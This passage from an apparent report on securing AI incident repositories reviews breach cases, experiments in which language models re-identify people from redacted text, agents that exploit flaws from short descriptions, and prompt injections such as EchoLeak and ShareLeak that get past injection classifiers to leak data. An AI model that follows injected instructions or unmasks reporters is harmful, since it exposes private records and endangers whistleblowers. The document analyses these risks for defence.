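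Suspected leaks are much more common than proven ones. In July 2025 attackers began exploiting flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents, about a day before the first fixes came out. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating whether a member of the programme had leaked the details. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative said that members had received them in three rounds between 24 June and 7 July, the day of the first known attacks. The timing is consistent with a leak, but attackers could also have worked the flaws out for themselves, since a researcher had demonstrated an earlier version of the attack at a public contest in May. In August, when Microsoft had still not confirmed a leak, Bloomberg reported that the company would stop giving working attack code to members in countries that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government, including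 China. Those members would instead get a written description at the same time as the fix.

The proposed US hub would face this problem from the start because it would give contributors privileged access. Microsoft's programme had a contract and a limited membership, and Microsoft had a strong motive to protect its own products, but a member still leaked working attack data.

### The P3 tip platform

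The largest case involves conversations and personal stories, so it is closer to a repository of chatbot incidents than a bug tracker is. P3 Global Intel, part of the American company Navigate360, provides software for receiving and managing anonymous tips. Its customers include police forces, the US military and Crime Stoppers programmes, non-profit groups that pass tips from the public to the police. About 30,000 schools also use it, according to *A Potential Breach of an Anonymous Tip App* (Langreo and Prothero, 2026). Pupils use such services to report classmates who are suicidal, abused or threatening violence.

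A hacker using the name "Internet Yiff Machine" claimed in March 2026 to have stolen 93 gigabytes of data from P3, including more than 8 million tips. Reuters reported the claim on 19 March in *Hacker Says They Compromised Millions of Confidential Police Tips* (2026) but could not verify it. Straight Arrow News, which first reported the breach in *Millions of 'anonymous' crime tips exposed in massive Crime Stoppers hack*, had received a copy of over 8.3 million records, dated from February 1987 to November 2025, and had reached tipsters whose details appeared in it. Navigate360's chief executive said at the time that the company had not confirmed any access to sensitive information.

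The company took seven months to confirm the breach. In a notice of 23 October, Navigate360 (2026) acknowledged that an outsider had copied data from one of its systems between 21 November 2025 and 5 March 2026. It said it discovered the breach on about 18 March, almost two weeks after the copying ended. The data might include names, addresses, dates of birth and Social Security numbers.

Navigate360 did not say how many records were involved. Cybernews' *Hackers steal 8.3M records from crime tip platform* puts the figure of 8.3 million beside the company's admission, which makes it look like part of that admission. The closest thing to official support comes from a customer, the Washoe County School District in Nevada, which put the wider breach at about 8.3 million records, according to IBTimes UK's *Nevada Demands Answers From Navigate360 After Hack*. The article adds that this is not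 a count of people. The figure had been in the press since March, and it is unclear whether the district had its own source for it. The total is credible because a news outlet held the files, but neither the company nor a regulator has publicly verified it. The same caution applies to the 1.5 million Canadian tips that the broadcaster CBC reported in October. Canada's privacy commissioner has not presented that figure as a final count, according to NetNewsLedger's *Crime Stoppers chapters advised to use phone-only tips after P3 breach* (2026).

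Some customers have published firmer figures for their own tips. Toronto Crime Stoppers counted 176,859 affected tips from January 2022 to November 2025, of which 12,392, or 7%, may contain personal information, according to Global News' *No evidence stolen Crime Stoppers data used for fraud, provider says*. In Nevada, whose school tip line SafeVoice runs on the same software, officials found that thieves had taken about 10% of the tips containing personal information. The Nevada Department of Education's public notice, *SafeVoice Nevada*, gives the dates November 2025 to March 2026 for this figure, but it is unclear whether people sent the tips in those months or the thieves were copying data then.

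How the hacker got in has not been confirmed. The hacker told Reuters by email that they had taken over a customer's account through social engineering (tricking a person into giving access), then exploited a software flaw to extract the data. Navigate360 did not describe the method in its notice. US senators Hassan and Banks asked the company how the break-in happened and whether it stored identifying information with the tips.

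Toronto Crime Stoppers never asks for a name, but people include details that identify them when they explain what they saw. Its staff remove those details before a tip goes to investigators. This de-identification protected the copy that the police received, but the originals stayed on P3's servers, and the thief took some of them. The flaw matters for any AI incident scheme that collects full accounts and passes on anonymised versions, as MITRE's does, because its protection against a break-in depends on what happens to the originals.

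Straight Arrow News found that P3 also stored chats between tipsters and the people handling their tips, with instructions for collecting rewards. The ID numbers and passwords that tipsters use to check on their submissions were stored in plain text. A confidential page for customers described a setting, off by default, that records tipsters' internet addresses for up to 90 days. P3 could hand these over on formal request in cases of serious misuse, such as threats to life. A scheme trying to stop false AI incident reports might want a similar record, but that record could be used to identify its reporters.

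The hackers appear to have acted out of hostility to the police rather than for money. They gave the data to Straight Arrow News and to Distributed Denial of Secrets, an organisation that archives leaked material and offered the data to selected journalists and researchers. Navigate360 has found no evidence of fraud or identity theft, the usual dangers after a theft of Social Security numbers. The company's statement does not address retaliation, which is the main danger to somebody who informed on a drug cartel.

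Because tips were anonymous, Nevada could not reliably work out whom to warn. A tip may name a pupil or relative who did not write it and omit the person who did, so the state issued a public notice instead. In 2024, CISA similarly lacked contact details for many of the people whom chemical plants had submitted for checks, so it asked the plants to tell them. Reports on AI agents would often contain the emails or account records of customers who had never heard of the repository.

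Customers also had trouble finding out what the thief had taken. Nevada received a preliminary report in June and further assessments in September and on 6 October, but considered that the later assessments lacked the detail to show the scale of the breach. Navigate360 sent Toronto a list of 14,973 names without saying whose they were. *Safety Company Acknowledges Hack 7 Months After Breach* (Satter, 2026) notes that officials in both countries complained that they got only partial information despite repeated requests.

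Navigate360 says it has added safeguards but has not described them. Among its customers, the Canadian Crime Stoppers Association told local programmes to avoid P3 and take tips only by telephone, several police forces stopped using the service, and Nevada asked about other suppliers. SafeVoice itself stayed open. Studies of reporters are better evidence than one case of how much such a breach reduces people's willingness to report.

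Hiring a supplier does not necessarily remove the operator's legal duties. CityNews' *Privacy commissioner opens investigation into Crime Stoppers data breach* (2026) reports that Canada's federal privacy commissioner is examining Navigate360's safeguards. Federal privacy law generally does not cover non-profit groups, but British Columbia's does. The province's commissioner is therefore investigating whether the local Crime Stoppers society took adequate steps to protect the tips, according to Fraser Valley News Network's *Following a CBC Report* (2026). Non-profits also run several AI incident collections, and a small non-profit would probably rent its software, as the Crime Stoppers programmes did.

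### Which controls would have mattered

| System | Route | Length of access | Known use of the data | Control most likely to have helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla's Bugzilla | Stolen account | About a year, possibly two | One flaw used against Firefox users | Two-factor authentication |
| Microsoft's bug database | Software flaw, then a weakly protected database | Not public | None found, on thin evidence | Separate network and stronger login |
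| HackerOne | Insider | 80 days | Duplicate reports sent to seven customers | Automatic checks on who opens which reports |
| CISA's chemical-security tool | Software flaw | Up to three days | None found | Earlier protection of the device, deletion of old records |
| Microsoft's sharing programme (2012) | Authorised recipient | Had the data legitimately | Attack code published | Sharing descriptions without working code |
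| P3 Global Intel | Stolen account, then software flaw (hacker's claim) | 104 days | Given to journalists and an archive | Deletion of old tips, limits on each account |

No single control appears in every row. Two-factor authentication would very probably have stopped Mozilla's intruder, who had only a password. It would not have stopped the HackerOne employee or DPTech, and it might not have stopped the P3 hacker, since someone who can talk a person into revealing a password can sometimes get the second code the same way.

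How well encryption protects data depends on where the keys are kept. At CISA, the intruder apparently could not reach them. At P3, a hacker using a customer's account might have received readable tips even from an encrypted database, because the software has to decrypt tips for its customers. Encrypting each customer's tips with a separate key would have been more useful, as long as the software flaw did not expose all the keys.

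Deleting data protects against both break-ins and insider leaks, since nobody can steal or leak a record that no longer exists. P3's oldest records were 38 years old, and Distributed Denial of Secrets criticised the practice of keeping tips indefinitely, even those the authorities had disregarded. If P3 had kept only the last two years of tips, the thief would have found a small fraction of the collection. Deletion hinders AI incident research, which looks for patterns over many years, but researchers rarely need the original conversation or a working attack once somebody has established the cause.

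Good logs of who read what made the consequences of these breaches much easier to deal with, although they did not prevent any of them. Mozilla could list the 185 entries the intruder had opened and make sure it had fixed every flaw in them. HackerOne could identify the culprit in a day. Navigate360, by contrast, had to hire a firm to go through the copied files, and some customers were still waiting for details seven months later. An AI repository could get the same benefit cheaply by recording every report that each account opens.

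Data can also be exposed without an attack. In 2023 a security researcher found millions of school records belonging to Raptor Technologies, another school-safety company, in unprotected databases. They included evacuation plans and information on pupils whom schools had flagged as threats. Langreo and Prothero report that the company quickly secured the files after the researcher alerted it. A regular check for databases open to the internet would have found these and would cost an AI incident scheme very little.

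### Why the cases give no breach rate

The cases prove that each of these routes is possible, but they cannot show how often breaches happen, because people find out about only some of them, and often by luck. The public knows about the breach of Microsoft's database because five former employees told a reporter about it four years later. The HackerOne case came to light because the employee contacted the victims, the DPTech leak because it contained a researcher's own data, and the P3 hack because the hackers went to the press. A list of known cases is most likely to miss secret theft for use by a government or criminal group, which should worry the operators of an AI incident scheme most.

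This also distorts the comparison between break-ins and insider leaks. Only one of the six cases involves an insider, but insiders could still be a large part of the risk, because an employee who copies reports during ordinary work leaves fewer signs than an intruder who logs in from abroad.

Estimating a yearly rate also requires knowing how many systems could have been breached, and nobody has counted the world's bug trackers, tip lines and confidential reporting schemes. If these six breaches were the only ones in the 15 years from 2012 through 2026, the rate would be 1% per system per year with 40 comparable systems (6 ÷ (40 × 15)) and 0.1% with 400. If only one breach in five becomes public, those rates rise to 5% and 0.5%. All the inputs are guesses, and the highest estimate is fifty times the lowest.

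Even for the known cases, most of the facts come from operators, who want a breach to look small, or from hackers, who want it to look large. At P3 the hacker's early claim has held up better than the company's early doubts, but that is one case, and other hackers have exaggerated. An AI incident scheme could improve the evidence for everyone by promising to publish an account of any breach, including how the attacker got in, the dates and the number of reports opened. Mozilla published all of this in 2015, and its case is still the most useful of the six.

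## Experiments on redacted reports and on language models that read them

Toronto Crime Stoppers removes identifying details from tips before passing them to the police, and many plans for sharing AI incident reports depend on the same step. It protects people only if readers cannot re-identify them, meaning work out who a de-identified record is about. Until recently, re-identification took a skilled person hours of searching, but language models that can search the web have made it much less work. They have also made it easier to turn a short description of a flaw into a working attack. If a scheme uses a language model to sort its reports, an attacker can also try to manipulate that model by filing a report.

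### Naming people from redacted text

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which professionals, including 125 scientists, told an AI interviewer how they used AI at work. Anthropic redacted some details before publication. The interviews are a fair stand-in for voluntary incident reports because people describe what they did in their own words, and some criticise colleagues or doubt their own skills.

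In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used a language model to pick out the 24 scientists who mentioned published work, then had an agent search the web for that work. The agent found the right publication for six of them. Some of these were theses with a single author, which identified the interviewee, while a paper with several authors only narrowed the choice. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. In several cases, the AI interviewer's follow-up questions drew out enough detail to identify a project that no single answer would have revealed. An incident form that keeps asking for more detail could have the same effect. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

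Two other groups tried to identify the scientists from the same interviews. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, named nine people correctly, as far as they could tell. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, confirmed six. Both groups had to judge the matches by hand, because the interviewees' names are not public. Ko and colleagues could not tell whether their six were the same people as Li's.

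Researchers can properly measure an attack's success only on people whose identity they already know. Lermen and colleagues took users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, and removed the links and other direct identifiers. In *AgentDoxx* (2026), Wen and Li, the same Li as above, generated interviews from the public details of real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. Ko and colleagues also tried search histories that AOL released in 2006 and ChatGPT conversations from their own research group. All the attackers in the table had web search.

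| Test | Material | Correctly named | Wrong names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 redacted interviews | 6 linked to a publication | 1 match rejected by hand |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 redacted interviews | 9 | 2 |
| Lermen and colleagues | 338 forum users, from edited summaries of their posts | 226 (67%) | 25 |
| Ko and colleagues | 40 search histories rich in personal clues | 10 confirmed | Not reported |
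| Ko and colleagues | 30 masked ChatGPT conversations | 1 person confirmed | Not reported |
| Wen and Li | 822 synthetic interviews | 47–48% for the five best attackers | 3–11% of confident answers for the six strongest |

The success rates differ so much largely because the researchers chose different kinds of people. The forum users had not hidden their names, and everyone in the synthetic interviews had a web page. Wen and Li used a smaller model on all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews and verified only 43 matches, or 3.4%. The rate for incident reports by ordinary employees is probably closer to this figure than to 67%. But at 3.4%, an attacker would still identify 340 people from a repository of 10,000 reports, and those with a distinctive job or project would run a much higher risk.

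Among all the names proposed by each of the six strongest attackers in Wen and Li's test, 18–45% were correct, but the figure rose to 89–97% for names the attackers marked as high-confidence. Someone with a stolen repository could therefore keep the high-confidence names and ignore the rest.

That becomes harder when most of the reporters have left no trace on the web. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the share of an attacker's answers that are correct:

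Precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of records whose author the attacker could find. Among those records, T is the share for which the attacker names the right author, and M is the share for which the attacker names someone else. F is the share of records with unfindable authors to which the attacker still attaches a name. Suppose T is 50%, M is 2% and F is 1%. If every author is findable, 96% of the names the attacker gives are correct. If only 1% of authors are findable, 33% are correct, because wrong names for the other 99% outnumber the correct names.

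The attacker can respond by requiring stronger evidence before naming anyone. From tests on Reddit accounts, Lermen and colleagues estimate that an attacker could keep 90% of answers correct and still find at least 9% of the findable people, even if only one person in 10,000 were findable. A larger pool of candidates also gives people little protection. When the researchers matched LinkedIn profiles to forum accounts, raising the number of candidates from 1,000 to 89,000 reduced the share of people found from 68% to 55%, with 90% of answers correct both times.

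Wrong answers can do harm too. When Wen and Li's attackers had the right name in their search results but answered wrongly, they named a specific innocent person 82% of the time. An employer looking for whoever wrote a critical report could punish the wrong employee.

Companies that sell language models could train them to refuse such requests, but this would not stop a determined attacker. Two of the five models that performed best in the attack were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the maker's safeguards. Three open-weight models identified 15–28% of the interviewees without web search, using only what they had learned in training.

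### How ordinary details single out one company

Companies want anonymity as well. Suppose a repository publishes the hypothetical broadband company's report that its customer-service agent pasted other customers' records into a reply. The published version omits the company's name, the attack message and the logs, but gives the sector, the week and the kind of failure. Suppose also that 2,000 companies in the country run such agents, and that outsiders can use news stories, customers' complaints and breach notices to link some of them to each detail. The numbers below are invented.

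| Detail | Precise version | Companies that fit | Coarse version | Companies that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sector | Broadband | 40 | Telecoms and utilities | 200 |
| Date | One week in March | 25 | First half of the year | 650 |
| Failure | Agent pasted other customers' records into an email | 6 | Any disclosure of customer data | 300 |

Even the rarest detail fits six companies. But if the three details are unrelated, we would expect only 0.0015 companies to fit all three by chance (2,000 × (40/2,000) × (25/2,000) × (6/2,000)). A reader who finds a company that fits can therefore be almost certain that it filed the report. In the coarse version, the same calculation gives about ten companies, so the reader cannot tell which one filed it.

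Details in real reports are often related, which can make the company harder to identify. If the same flaw affected every broadband provider that used the product that week, several would fit the precise version. The company is most exposed when its failure is unusual, and others can often learn the most from unusual failures. Another provider would not learn from the coarse version that incoming emails can make its agent give away records.

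Coarsening can also fail when two repositories do it differently. *Privacy and Confidentiality in Process Mining* (2021) describes an "intersection attack", in which someone combines separately generalised releases about overlapping groups until a single record remains. One repository might publish "broadband, first half of the year" and another "telecoms and utilities, second week of March". A reader who realises that both entries describe the same incident can recover the exact sector and week. Repositories that receive the same reports would therefore need to agree on their categories.

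Experiments on identifying companies may not show how well a small company can stay anonymous. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025), for example, has language models guess which company held an earnings call, but its 35 companies include AT&T and Disney, about which models have read a great deal. Less has been written about a regional broadband provider, but its customers and competitors may know things about it that no model has read.

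### What automated redaction removes

Most redaction software masks set categories of information, such as names, addresses and telephone numbers. This once seemed enough to stop human readers from identifying people who were not famous. When *Textwash* (2022) tested its software, readers could still name about 18% of the famous people in redacted descriptions, but only 2% of the semi-famous ones.

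Language models do better. Wen and Li tested several treatments on 143 synthetic interviews, each already solved by at least one of their attackers. The table gives the average success rate of 12 attackers, including three that lowered the average because they ran on older, weaker models.

| Treatment | Average success of attackers |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Masking names and similar items | 62% |
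| Masking, then paraphrasing | 46% |
| Removing passages that a trained model marked as identifying | 35% |
| Replacing true details with false ones | 34% |

After the software masked the interviews, at least one attacker still named the person in 85% of them. The software had changed only 0.42% of the characters, because people revealed who they were through ordinary phrases, such as a description of their role together with a project and a time span.

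False details gave slightly better protection than removing passages, but they would suit an incident repository poorly because its users would learn from events that never happened. They also fooled some attackers less than expected, because those attackers took the contradictions for transcription errors and kept the right name. Removing the marked passages is more promising. Wen and Li trained a small model on records of attackers' searches to learn which phrases led to a name, and it had to delete only 2.6% of the characters. However, those records came from the same attackers the model then had to defeat, and a new attacker might use other clues.

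*RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 redaction tools on invented medical appointments, meetings and chatbot conversations built around realistic American demographic profiles. A language model acted as the attacker and succeeded if it recovered a direct identifier, such as a telephone number, or a combination of details that the person probably shared with fewer than five people in the United States.

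After redaction, the attacker still succeeded in 44% of cases on average when the text stated details plainly, and in 69% when it gave them in unusual formats. When the text only implied the details, redaction reduced the success rate only from 32% to 28%. Krčo and colleagues had picked profiles that were easy to single out, so their results are better for comparing tools than for predicting how many real people an attacker could identify.

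Reports on AI agents would often contain unusual formats. A trace may hold a customer's name inside a file path, a database query or a garbled tool response, where a redaction tool built for normal sentences could miss it. On plainly stated details, the attacker beat Presidio, Microsoft's widely used tool, in 48% of English texts but 88% of Spanish ones. European authorities will receive reports in many languages, so they would have to test their tools in each.

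Stricter redaction also removes useful text. Microsoft's Azure tool, the safest overall, often deleted words that identified nobody. *Anonymising Clinical Data for Secondary Use* (2023) describes the same problem with accounts of adverse events in drug trials, which resemble incident reports. Redacting a typical account reduced the risk of identification but made the text minimally useful for understanding how the treatment had affected the patient.

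A redaction tool can be more precise if it is given a list of what to look for. In one of Krčo and colleagues' tests, a language model rewrote the text repeatedly while a second model tried to identify the person. The second model succeeded in only 2% of the plainly worded cases when the rewriting model had a full list of the relevant details, and in 44% when the list was incomplete. Nobody could write the full list in advance for a new kind of AI failure, so a person who understands the incident would have to check what the software had left in.

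A repository could also attack its own reports before releasing them. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) uses this approach on texts about companies. A model masks the text, which is then tested to see whether the company is still identifiable. If it is, the model paraphrases the text and the test is repeated. This would catch the worst mistakes, but a different attacker might still succeed against a report that passes.

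### Re-identification by the repository's own model

Staff may also expose people by accident when they ask a language model to look for patterns across reports. Ko and colleagues built 60 pairs of small tables. Exactly one person appeared in both tables of each pair, anonymously in one of them. They asked models a harmless question, such as whether customers who write more reviews also spend more. Claude 4.5 linked the person's two records without being asked to in 70–80% of cases, and GPT-5 did so in up to 25%. An analyst who asks whether incidents at two companies have a common cause could get an answer that reveals who reported them.

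When users asked harmless questions, telling Claude 4.5 to protect privacy cut its rate of linking people from 77% to 7%, while the share of tasks it completed fell only from 97% to 92%. When users asked about a particular person, the same kind of instruction almost stopped Claude 4.5 from linking records, but it completed only 45% of its tasks, down from 99%. GPT-5 linked records just as rarely and still completed 82%. A reporting scheme would have to test its own model, since the same instruction can make one model unhelpful while barely affecting another.

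A model that withholds a name may still have found it. When Wen and Li gave their attacking models a privacy instruction, the average success rate fell from 75% to 22%. But in 37% of the cases in which a model declined to name anyone, its searches had found the right person. A repository that uses such a model should protect the model's search records, which may contain the name, as carefully as the original reports, or not give the model web access.

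### How much of a flaw has to leak

Redaction is also meant to keep attackers from learning how to exploit an unpatched vulnerability. In a 2023 open letter, security experts claimed that a skilled person can reconstruct a flaw just from knowing that it exists. If they are right, redaction is pointless for this purpose. Researchers can test the claim in experiments with AI agents, because they can control exactly what the attacker knows.

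*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 15 published flaws in real software. GPT-4 exploited 87% of the flaws when given their public descriptions, but just one (7%) when it knew only that the software had some flaw. The sample is small and the model is old, but the short descriptions made a large difference to the attacker's success.

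Later agents are much better at using descriptions. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,507 known flaws in 188 open-source projects. For each one, an agent receives a short description of the flaw and the code from before the fix, and has to trigger the flaw. The best agent triggered about 12% of them when the benchmark appeared in June 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic reported 83% for Claude Mythos Preview. Triggering a flaw usually means making the program crash, which is easier than taking over the computer it runs on.

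Published fixes also help attackers by showing which lines of code were wrong. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of AI agents that works from public vulnerability records and linked material, including fixes. The system reproduced 428 of 841 flaws (51%), at an average cost of less than three dollars each.

The open letter's claim therefore goes too far if it means that merely knowing a product has a flaw is enough. There is good evidence for a weaker claim, that for open-source software a sentence or two on where the flaw is and what it does is often enough. This weakens the defence Pustozerova and colleagues suggest, in which a company keeps the full trace and discloses only a summary. Disclosing only the summary protects the broadband company's own secrets, but a thief who gets it has a good starting point for attacking other companies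 that use the same product. Until a fix is out, the summary needs nearly as much protection as the full report.

All three tests used ordinary software, and AI products differ from it in ways that could help or hinder an attacker. Their code and models are often secret, and the same message may work once and fail the next time. But an attack on an AI agent can consist of plain sentences, so someone who learns that hidden text in a complaint makes the agent hand over records can try variations without programming skill. A one-line description of a flaw could therefore be more useful for attacking many agents than for attacking a web server.

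Better tools for finding flaws also make stolen reports about them less valuable. Bynario used AI to search macOS for flaws and didn't need a stolen list. A stolen report still saves the attacker the search, and it may confirm that an attack works against a particular company's systems, which searching public code would not show.

### Language models that sort incoming reports

Staff at a reporting scheme who receive more reports than they can read will be tempted to use a language model for triage. The model could check whether each report is complete, judge its urgency, look for duplicates and send it to the right person. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit AI agents that file or analyse reports, making them disclose information that nobody meant to release.

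The likely method is a prompt injection. An injected instruction can make a model leak data only if an outsider can get text to the model, the model can read private records, and it can send data out. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025.

Two disclosed flaws in Microsoft products show how the conditions combine. Aim Security found EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) in Microsoft 365 Copilot, and Capsule Security found ShareLeak (CVE-2026-21520) in Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own agents. The last row of the table compares these with a hypothetical, badly designed triage system.

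| System | Text from an outsider | Private records | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | An email | The user's messages and documents | A web address that the user's software contacted automatically |
| Copilot Studio agent (ShareLeak) | An entry in a public form | Customer records in connected lists | The agent's email tool |
| Triage model | An incident report | Other incident reports | Replies to reporters, links or images in summaries |

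Of the two flaws, ShareLeak is more relevant to an incident scheme, which also invites strangers to fill in a form. Researchers reported both flaws, and Microsoft has fixed them. The flaws show that the attack works on widely used products, but not how often anyone has used it.

Unlike an ordinary inbox, an incident repository may also receive honest reports that contain working injections. The broadband company would include the attacker's complaint, with its hidden instructions, as evidence. A triage model that reads the report might follow those instructions, as the customer-service agent did, even if no one had planned to attack the repository.

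Both Microsoft products had protection meant to recognise and block malicious text. EchoLeak got past a classifier built to detect injected instructions. In Capsule Security's test of ShareLeak, a safety mechanism flagged the request as suspicious, but the data still went out.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. Attackers who adapted to each defence got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

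Models have become more resistant to prompt injection, but an attacker can keep trying. According to figures Anthropic published in November 2025, a single injection attempt against Claude Opus 4.5 worked about 5% of the time, and at least one of ten attempts worked about a third of the time. Newer models may do better, and a single attempt could be far less likely to succeed. But even if each attempt had only a 0.1% chance, someone who filed 1,000 reports would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts were independent (1 − 0.999^1,000). In a scheme that accepts anonymous reports, it would be hard to tell that one person had sent them all.

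Filtering is also a poor fit for incident reports because the scheme is meant to collect text that looks like an attack. A filter strict enough to stop real attacks would also discard the most useful security reports.

Removing one of the three conditions works better because it does not depend on recognising an attack. The scheme needs text from outsiders, so it has two options. It can show the model one report at a time and nothing else, so that a manipulated model can leak only what the attacker sent. Or it can give the model no way to send anything out. The model would then choose from a fixed set of categories that only staff can see, and could not send emails, open web pages or write summaries with live links. A scheme that did both would still be protected if one of them failed.

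Each restriction also stops the model from doing something useful. A model that sees one report at a time cannot spot duplicates, so staff would need a separate search tool to find them. A model that cannot send email cannot acknowledge reports, though a simple program could send the same acknowledgement to everyone who submits one.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tests a more flexible version of this idea. One model plans the task from the user's request without reading any outside text. A second model reads the outside text but cannot use tools. Ordinary software tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks transfers that the operator's rules forbid. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with injected instructions, the system completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. This loss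 is small, and the protection holds however the attacker words the message, provided the rules cover the transfer.

None of this stops an attacker from influencing the model's decisions. An attacker could word a report so that the model rates it as urgent and genuine reports move down the queue, or so that a competitor's product gets blamed. If the model processes several reports together, text in one might cause it to dismiss the others. Processing each report separately prevents that, and staff who regularly check a random sample of the model's decisions would notice some of the remaining errors.

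### How real repositories differ from the laboratory

The attackers in the re-identification tests were strangers with a web browser, whereas the people most likely to punish a reporter are colleagues and managers. *Anonpsy* (2026) gives an idea of what experts can recognise. Psychiatrists compared case histories with versions that software had rewritten to hide the patient's identity. One called a language model's version "more of a paraphrase". In another case, changing the patient's demographic details did not hide the distinctive course of the rituals and fears. An engineer who spent a week repairing the broadband company's agent would probably recognise the incident in any version detailed enough to be useful.

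A thief with a whole repository could also compare several reports by the same person, which most of the tests did not allow. Lermen and colleagues matched Reddit users across two sets of posts by the films they discussed. With 90% of their matches correct, they identified 3% of the users who had mentioned one film in both sets and 48% of those who had mentioned at least ten. Giving regular reporters a permanent pseudonym would make this matching easier. Using a new case number for each report would make it harder, but would not hide a writer who keeps making the same complaint about the same product.

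The tests also measure only what could be identified when they were run, whereas a published report stays available. Li rejected one of seven confident matches because the scientist's main project was apparently still under review, and expected that the person might become identifiable once the paper came out. Similarly, a court case or news story could identify the company behind an anonymous report years after a repository released it.

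In some ways, a repository is harder to attack than the systems in these experiments. A laboratory attacker already has the text, but someone who wants a confidential report must first steal it. Researchers testing prompt injections can also see at once whether an attempt worked and adjust the next one. If a reporting scheme sends everyone the same acknowledgement, an attacker cannot tell from it how the model reacted and would have to send many more reports to find an attack that works, which gives staff more chances to notice.

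## Mathematical designs for sharing incident data without exposing it

Redaction often fails because ordinary phrases can identify the person or company that filed a report. A repository could avoid this problem by publishing only counts of each kind of failure. Cryptographers have also designed ways for companies to compute a combined total without showing anyone their individual figures, and ways to keep a report locked until a second person complains about the same thing. Many of these methods come with mathematical proofs, but each proof covers one property and depends on assumptions about who cooperates and who lies.

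### What an attacker can learn from totals

Pustozerova and colleagues consider publishing incident reports only in aggregate to keep a company's secrets from its competitors. They warn that an attacker who knows the release rules could get around this protection with a Sybil attack, which uses many false identities or submissions to gain influence or information.

Suppose a repository publishes a category only when it holds at least five reports. A rival of the hypothetical broadband company suspects that the company's customer-service agent has leaked records. The rival files four false reports under "broadband, agent disclosed customer data", each from an invented person. If the category then appears, it must contain at least one report that the rival did not write. If only one other broadband provider in the country runs such an agent, the rival also knows whose incident it was. If the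 repository publishes the exact count, the rival can subtract four to find the number of genuine reports.

Raising the threshold to 50 would force the rival to file 49 false reports, which is little extra work for someone with a language model. Checking reporters' identities would be a better defence, but a scheme that promises anonymity cannot do it.

Some attacks don't require false reports. If a category goes from 12 reports to 13 in the week after a rumour about a company, readers can guess who filed the new one. The National Academies' *Federal Statistics, Multiple Data Sources, and Privacy Protection* (2017) explains that correct, simple statistics can breach someone's privacy when an attacker combines them with other information. Wu's course notes on such attacks add that an attacker can reconstruct some or all of the underlying data from many statistics, even slightly inaccurate ones.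 Wu considers this inevitable unless the publisher limits what it reveals.

### Adding noise to the counts

Differential privacy, which computer scientists introduced in 2006, limits how much any single report can change the probability of any published result. The repository adds a random number, called noise, to each count before publishing it, and chooses the amount of noise to meet that limit.

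To state this exactly, let D and D′ be two collections that differ by one report, let M be the publishing procedure, and let S be any set of possible results. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. Adding or removing one report changes a count by at most 1, so the differential privacy inequality holds if the noise added to the count comes from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, which peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. If ε is 0.5, the scale is 2 and the standard deviation is about 2.8. Since e^0.5 is about 1.65, any published number is at most about 1.65 times as likely with a given report in the collection as without it.

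The rival now learns much less from its four false reports. The true count is five if the broadband company filed a report and four if it did not, but either count could produce a published figure of 5.3. If the rival thought beforehand that there was a 50% chance of a report, the published figure can raise that estimate to 62% at most. This holds even if the rival wrote every other report in the collection. The repository must also apply its threshold of five to the noisy count, because applying it to the true count would still reveal whether the company filed a report.

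The protection weakens each time the repository publishes another statistic based on the same report. The broadband company's report might count toward a monthly total, an annual total, a table by sector and a table by product. With ε at 0.5 for each, the bound becomes 1.65^4, or about 7.4, and the rival's confidence could rise from 50% to 88%. To keep the overall bound at 1.65, the repository would have to add four times as much noise to each release.

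Even with a single release, noise makes small counts unreliable. The table shows the range that would contain the published figure 95% of the time.

| True count | Published count | Largest error in that range |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −3 to 9 | 200% |
| 30 | 24 to 36 | 20% |
| 300 | 294 to 306 | 2% |

A true count of 3 would appear as zero or less about 11% of the time, and an empty category would appear as 3 or more equally often. In a table with 200 empty categories, about 22 would show three or more reports. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that rare combinations of categories can disappear under the noise. This is a serious drawback for AI incident repositories, which exist partly to notice new kinds of failure early, when there are only a few reports.

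The calculation also covers only a single report. If the broadband company files five reports in the same category, they change the count by 5, and the bound for the company as a whole rises to e^2.5, or about 12. To prevent this, the repository could add five times as much noise. It could also count each company only once per category, but the result would be the number of companies affected instead of the number of incidents. Staff would also need to know which reports come from the same company, and in an anonymous scheme they may not.

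Differential privacy limits what readers can infer from published figures. It doesn't protect the original reports, so the people who file them still have to trust the repository's staff and security. It also doesn't remove false reports from the count, so a saboteur who files 100 of them raises the published figure by about 100.

### Categories instead of narrative

Pustozerova and colleagues recommend replacing narrative text with fixed categories, each broad enough to contain a sufficient number of reports. They give VERIS (Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing) as an example. VERIS, which was made for ordinary security incidents, records who acted, what they did, which asset they affected, and whether the asset lost confidentiality, integrity or availability. In a version adapted to AI, the broadband company's report might shrink to "outside attacker, prompt injection, customer-service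 agent, customer data disclosed".

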